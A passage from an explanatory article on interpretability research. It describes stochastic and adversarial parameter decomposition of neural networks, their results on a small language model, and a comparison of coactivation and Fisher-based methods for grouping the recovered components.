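The two methods give different results for the network with 100 inputs and 50 neurons. Both find one piece per input in the matrix leading into the neurons. In the matrix leading out of them, APD found about 100 components, while SPD found a single mechanism of rank 50 that is active on every input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* attributes APD's result to a poor choice of k. This is plausible, but the researchers had been unsure of the right answer for this matrix beforehand, so it is a less clear test than the other matrix. SPD is also sensitive to the strength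 of its penalty on g. When the penalty is too weak, several pieces become active for one input, and when it is too strong, SPD splits the rank-50 mechanism into about 100 parts. In networks with two or three MLP layers, SPD's results also varied with the random seed.

### Adversarial parameter decomposition

Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, made two main changes to SPD so that it could handle a whole language model. They call the result adversarial parameter decomposition, abbreviated VPD because APD was already in use.

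The first change is that VPD also searches for harmful masks, because random masks seldom include the most harmful combinations in a large network. Suppose a network has 1,000 supposedly unimportant pieces, and removing one raises the output by 0.01 for half of them and lowers it by 0.01 for the rest. Removing random amounts of all 1,000 typically changes the output by about 0.09, because most of the effects cancel. Removing only the 500 pieces whose removal raises the output changes it by 5. VPD finds harmful masks by gradient ascent, adjusting them step by step to make the error as large as possible without going below any piece's g. It then trains the decomposition to withstand them.

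VPD also penalises pieces that are important too often, because a rank-one piece can combine two mechanisms. If uv₁ᵀ and uv₂ᵀ write to the same direction u, their sum u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ still has rank one. If the network uses each of them on a different 10% of inputs, the merged piece is important on 20% of inputs. The total importance is the same either way, so SPD does not favour separating them. VPD's extra penalty grows slightly faster than f, the fraction of inputs on which a piece is important. With a penalty of f^1.1, for example, the merged piece has a penalty of 0.170, and the two separate pieces have a combined penalty of 0.159.

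VPD adds a remainder to the pieces of a weight matrix so that they sum exactly to the matrix. It treats the remainder as unimportant on every input, so the network must work without it, and a fifth loss keeps it small. Bushnaq and colleagues compare the result to a singular value decomposition that allows more pieces than the matrix's rank and chooses them by their effects on the output.

### A language model in about 10,000 pieces

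They applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on a large collection of text called the Pile. They decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices but not the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back. VPD could use up to 38,912 pieces and used 9,972. On average, 205 of the pieces in use, or 2.1%, were important at each token. The average per layer ranged from 19 in the second layer to 92 in the last.

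How well these pieces reproduce the model depends on what one does with the others:

| Version of the model | Loss per token | Share of original training needed to reach this loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainders | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces removed by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

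Keeping only the important pieces raises perplexity from about 15 to 19. The same drop in performance looks worse in the last column, because language models make most of their improvement early in training and improve slowly afterwards. Bushnaq and colleagues compare these shares with a published figure of 10% for GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder replacing one layer. VPD replaces almost the whole network, which counts in its favour, but the models differ so much in size and training that the comparison means little.

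The adversarial results are weaker. After 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83. This means roughly that the masked model assigns a little under half the original probability to tokens the original model predicted. The divergence rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320, when the predictions had almost nothing in common with the original ones. The search can reduce pieces only as far as their causal importance allows, so removing some combinations of supposedly removable pieces changes the predictions greatly.

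Bushnaq and colleagues want this robustness because without it a decomposition can be meaningless. One could create a separate component for every training text, call it important on that text alone, and choose its weights to give the right output. Keeping only the important component would then reproduce every prediction, but the components would form a lookup table with no connection to how the network works. Removing only some of the unimportant components reveals this problem, because the remaining components interfere with each other.

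They suggest aiming for robustness to the removals that researchers would actually want to make rather than complete robustness, because a search can always add up small amounts of noise from parts of the network that an input doesn't use, as in the example with 1,000 pieces. They have no rule for how many search steps this goal corresponds to. They think a better search during training could make the decomposition much more robust.

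### Attention computations shared between heads

In an attention layer, each head scores how relevant every earlier token is to the current one. Two matrices determine the score: the query matrix acts on the current token, and the key matrix acts on the earlier one. Once both are sums of rank-one pieces, so is the score. Let x be the activations at the current token and z those at the earlier one, and ignore the distance between the tokens for the moment. The score in one head is then

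Σ (v_q · x)(u_q · u_k)(v_k · z),

where the sum runs over all pairs of a query piece u_q v_qᵀ and a key piece u_k v_kᵀ. The first factor measures how strongly the current token activates the query piece, and the last does the same for the earlier token and the key piece. The middle factor is a property of the weights. It differs between heads, and in this model it also changes with the distance between the tokens. The second layer has 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces in use, so each score is a sum of 720 terms that researchers can examine separately.

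Most query and key pieces in this layer have substantial weights in several heads. One query-key pair makes the model attend to the last few tokens. Removing its query piece reduced attention to recent tokens in several heads at once, while removing other query pieces had little effect. The pair therefore describes this behaviour better than any one head does. Earlier work would have credited the behaviour to a single "previous token head", and this layer has a head that fits that description. The pair is not selective, since its pieces are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens.

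Another query piece helps recognise phrases such as "it is" and "there are". It responds strongly to most forms of "to be" and similar verbs, but it is usually important only when a word like "it" or "there" came earlier, because it affects the attention score only when a matching key piece is also active. Its causal importance therefore gives a more accurate description of the piece than its strongest activations, which would give the wrong one. The detector sometimes mistakenly links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

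### How the model predicts "her"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of pieces that keeps this prediction likely even under harmful masks, and found 150. They then used gradients to estimate how strongly each piece influences the others. The two strongest routes to "her" are:

1. At "princess", pieces of the first layer's MLP respond to the word. Attention in the last layer copies the information that the word is female to the next position, "lost", as part of its general habit of attending to recent tokens. A piece of that layer's output matrix then raises the probability of "her".
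2. At "lost", first-layer pieces that respond to verbs activate pieces in the third layer's MLP, which make pronouns such as "her" more likely.

Removing the output piece in the first route from the full model changes the model's top prediction to "his". This is good evidence that the piece matters, because the test doesn't depend on the gradient estimates. But one of the MLP pieces in the same route is polysemantic. It responds to female names and words about women but also to other contexts, many of them scientific, so the decomposition still has the problem that made neurons hard to interpret.

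When the researchers searched without harmful masks, they found a set of six pieces, almost exactly those in the two routes. Running the model with only these six gives "her" a probability of 0.895, compared with the original 0.586. The same six pieces also predict "her" after "The lady lost". They would be an excellent explanation of the behaviour by the usual standard, but the probability falls below 0.0005 when harmful masks bring back some of the other pieces. The six can produce "her" on their own but can't suppress the parts of the network that favour other words.

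The set of 150 does better, at 0.443 under harmful masks, but still not as well as the original. It is also much harder to understand, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't claim to have explained all of it.

These results weaken the sufficiency test from the first section, in which a few units count as sufficient if they reproduce a behaviour alone. Bushnaq and colleagues expect the same problem in any circuit found by masking without an adversarial search. Such circuits would include the roughly 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement, although nobody has shown that those neurons would fail an adversarial search.

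A comparison with "The prince lost his crown" suggests that the routes are real, even if incomplete. Of the 150 pieces for the princess, 95 reappear at the same positions for the prince, including those that respond to "lost" but not those that carry the female attribute. Running the princess sentence with the six main pieces for the prince makes the model predict "his", which suggests that male pronouns are its default.

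The team also traced how the model closes the bracket in "< u , v >". Of the 158 pieces they kept, two in the MLPs had the largest direct effects on the closing bracket. Removing both from the full model lowered the closing bracket's probability from 0.547 to 0.046, and much of the lost probability went to other closing marks. The model apparently still detected an open bracket but no longer identified which kind it was.

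### Comparisons with transcoders and neurons

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD mainly with transcoders, the sparse approximations of MLPs from the first section. With each method trained in its usual way, replacing all four MLPs raised the loss less with VPD than with transcoders for the same number of active units, under three ways of counting units. But this test favours VPD because the loss depends on the final output, which VPD learns to reproduce, while ordinary transcoders learn to reproduce each layer's activations. When the researchers gave the methods matching objectives, VPD no longer did better in every comparison. Its remaining advantage was that it performed reasonably on objectives it hadn't trained on, where the transcoders did worse.

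In the readability test, a language model was shown several texts on which a unit was active and one on which it wasn't, and asked to pick the odd one out. VPD's pieces did about as well as the ordinary transcoder features they would replace, and better than features from transcoders trained on the final output. This result required ignoring causal importances below 0.1, which removes many weak and noisy cases. The threshold seems reasonable because it has little effect on the model's loss.

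VPD's clearest advantage over transcoders is that the number of components it finds depends less on the size the researcher chooses. A larger transcoder usually splits broad features into narrower ones, so it finds more of them. VPD used about the same number of components when researchers gave it between half and four times its normal capacity. Splitting components further doesn't help because the narrower ones would still have to add up to the original weights and be removable in any combination. The constant number is an encouraging sign of stability, but it doesn't by itself show that VPD finds the same components each time.

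These comparisons leave out neurons. Since Arora and colleagues found that neurons are much better units for circuits than earlier work had suggested, it would be useful to know how many neurons the same predictions require under harmful masks. The results show that VPD can compete with transcoders on a small model, but without that count they don't show that its pieces improve on neurons, which every network already has.

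### Editing emoticons

Components that sum to the weights can also be edited. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model turn every emoticon into a surprised face, with "o" instead of ")" after ":", while still treating colons normally elsewhere. They found six components in one MLP matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon, and chose one to edit. A rank-one component uvᵀ responds to activations along v and writes along u, so they kept v and replaced u with a direction that raises the probability of "o".

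The edit worked, but LoRA, a standard method that trains a low-rank addition to a weight matrix, did better when it had enough examples. With 947 examples, LoRA gave a better trade-off between producing "o" and leaving other predictions unchanged, both near the emoticons and in the rest of the text. With only 10 examples, it still did better near the emoticons but worse elsewhere. Editing by hand may therefore be useful when examples are scarce. Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose this task because the model had several pieces devoted to emoticons, so the success rate on behaviours chosen at random would probably be lower.

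They list several other limits. The model is small, and they studied only a few of its behaviours. Their diagrams show how strongly pieces influence one another on a given text, but not the function that connects them, so nobody can compute the model's output from a diagram. They also have no general measure of how simple a component is, and rank and frequency are only stand-ins for one.

### Grouping the pieces

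SPD and VPD find pieces of single matrices, but a mechanism may need several pieces in several layers, so the pieces have to be grouped. VPD includes a method that groups pieces by whether they are important at the same token. The method misses mechanisms whose parts act at different tokens, and the VPD paper rarely uses it.

Mayner, in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, tested whether Fisher geometry groups the pieces better than coactivation does. The page comes from Goodfire, the company behind VPD, and hasn't been peer reviewed. It also expands the "V" in VPD as "variational", though it stands for "adversarial". Mayner kept the decompositions fixed and changed only the measure of similarity between pieces. Two pieces are similar by coactivation if they tend to have high causal importance on the same inputs, and by Fisher cosine if they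 affect the output in similar ways. He also tried K-FAC, which accounts for more than output effects, along with several other measures and controls. Before running the main test, he predicted Fisher cosine would beat coactivation.

Fisher cosine and coactivation can disagree about which components to group. For example, one component might respond to "princess" and another to "actress", with both making "her" more likely. Fisher cosine would tend to group them because their effects on the output are similar, but coactivation would keep them apart because they are important on different inputs.

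The score is the adjusted Rand index, which compares two ways of dividing the same items into groups. It counts the pairs of items that both divisions put together, then corrects for chance:

(shared pairs − expected shared pairs) / (maximum − expected shared pairs).

For example, let the correct groups be {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and suppose a method returns {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. The correct division puts 6 pairs together and the method puts 7 together, with 4 pairs in common. There are 15 pairs in all, so chance would give 6 × 7/15 = 2.8 in common. The index uses the average of 6 and 7, or 6.5, as the maximum. The score is therefore (4 − 2.8)/(6.5 − 2.8) = 0.32. Identical divisions score 1, and random ones score about 0.

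The main test used 20 decompositions of toy networks, 15 from SPD and 5 from VPD, and gave every method the correct number of groups. Another test used 27 artificial decompositions with groups that Mayner planted. The table also includes results for the 67-million-parameter model, where the correct groups are unknown. For that model, he measured how much the predictions changed when the model kept only some of the groups, so a positive number means a method did worse than coactivation.

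| Similarity measure | Toy networks: index | Toy networks: pair score | Planted groups: index | Language model: extra error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coactivation | 0.99 | 0.997 | −0.002 | 0 |
| K-FAC | 0.25 | 0.942 | 0.31 | +0.011 |
| Fisher cosine | −0.01 | 0.422 | 0.36 | +0.011 |
| Control without output directions | −0.02 | 0.449 | −0.09 | +0.007 |

In the toy networks, coactivation recovered the groups almost perfectly, while Fisher cosine did no better than chance. This clearly contradicts Mayner's prediction.

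The pair score is the probability that a pair from the same mechanism gets a higher similarity than a pair from different ones, so 0.5 is chance. It shows that K-FAC contains information about the mechanisms, but even a score of 0.942 can lead to poor groups because wrong pairs far outnumber correct ones. With 100 mechanisms of two pieces each, there are 100 correct pairs and 19,800 wrong ones, and about 1,150 wrong pairs would outrank a correct one on average. K-FAC's average also combines very different scores, 0.80 on the VPD decompositions and only about 0.06 on the SPD ones.

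Fisher cosine's pair score of 0.422 is below chance, which is harder to explain. If these networks have a separate mechanism for each output, as SPD's analysis of such networks suggests, pieces of the same mechanism should affect the output in similar ways. The score is surprising enough to be worth trying to reproduce independently.

Coactivation also has an advantage unrelated to geometry, because it compares causal importances, which the decomposition learned during training to show which pieces each input needs. In the toy networks, a mechanism is by design the set of pieces that handle one input feature. If the decomposition has worked, those pieces are important on the same inputs, so coactivation can identify the mechanism almost directly. Its score therefore reflects both whether SPD and VPD worked and how well coactivation groups pieces.

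The planted groups lacked that advantage. Their causal importances carried no useful information, so coactivation failed, while Fisher cosine and K-FAC recovered part of the structure. Mayner warns against treating this as a win for Fisher geometry, because coactivation wasn't working. In a further set of artificial cases, Fisher cosine lost badly when pieces with separate triggers had the same effect on the output, like "princess" and "actress" above. Its average lead of 0.16 across the whole set was too uncertain to count.

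For the test on the language model, Mayner had planned to take the texts for grouping and testing from separate documents, but the dataset doesn't record which document a passage came from. He instead wrote a new plan that separated individual passages, and finalized it before looking at the test results. All the alternatives to coactivation did worse. The differences in the table are small in absolute terms but not relative to the average error, which was only 0.008 across the three main methods on the validation passages. Fisher cosine and K-FAC did worse even than the control that ignores output directions. Coactivation has a similar advantage here, though, because VPD trained the causal importances to keep predictions accurate when it removes pieces.

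Mayner also tested specific behaviours, such as predicting "her" after "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to". Removing the groups chosen by coactivation made "her" about 1.5 million times less likely, while removing those chosen by K-FAC made it about 6 times less likely. Keeping only the coactivation groups restored almost the whole prediction, but keeping only the K-FAC groups restored almost none of it. He concludes that coactivation finds groups that matter more for the behaviour.

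But the size of the first effect suggests that those groups contain more than the components that predict "her". The model has 50,277 possible tokens, so uniform guessing would give "her" a probability of about 0.00002. After the removal, its probability was at most 0.0000007, well below chance. Removing coactivation's groups had a larger effect on the target than removing those of K-FAC or the other geometric measure, but it also disturbed unrelated text much more. Mayner's rule, fixed in advance, gave priority to the effects on the target.

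All of these groupings start from pieces that SPD, VPD or Mayner's planted examples supplied. The experiment therefore doesn't test eigenvectors of the Hessian or the Fisher matrix as units, and a poor score for K-FAC here is compatible with its success in separating memorised text. The experiment suggests that, for grouping existing pieces, knowing which inputs each piece matters for is more useful than knowing how it changes the output. Grouping pieces by their ordinary activations, without the learned causal importances, would show how much of that advantage comes from VPD's own training.
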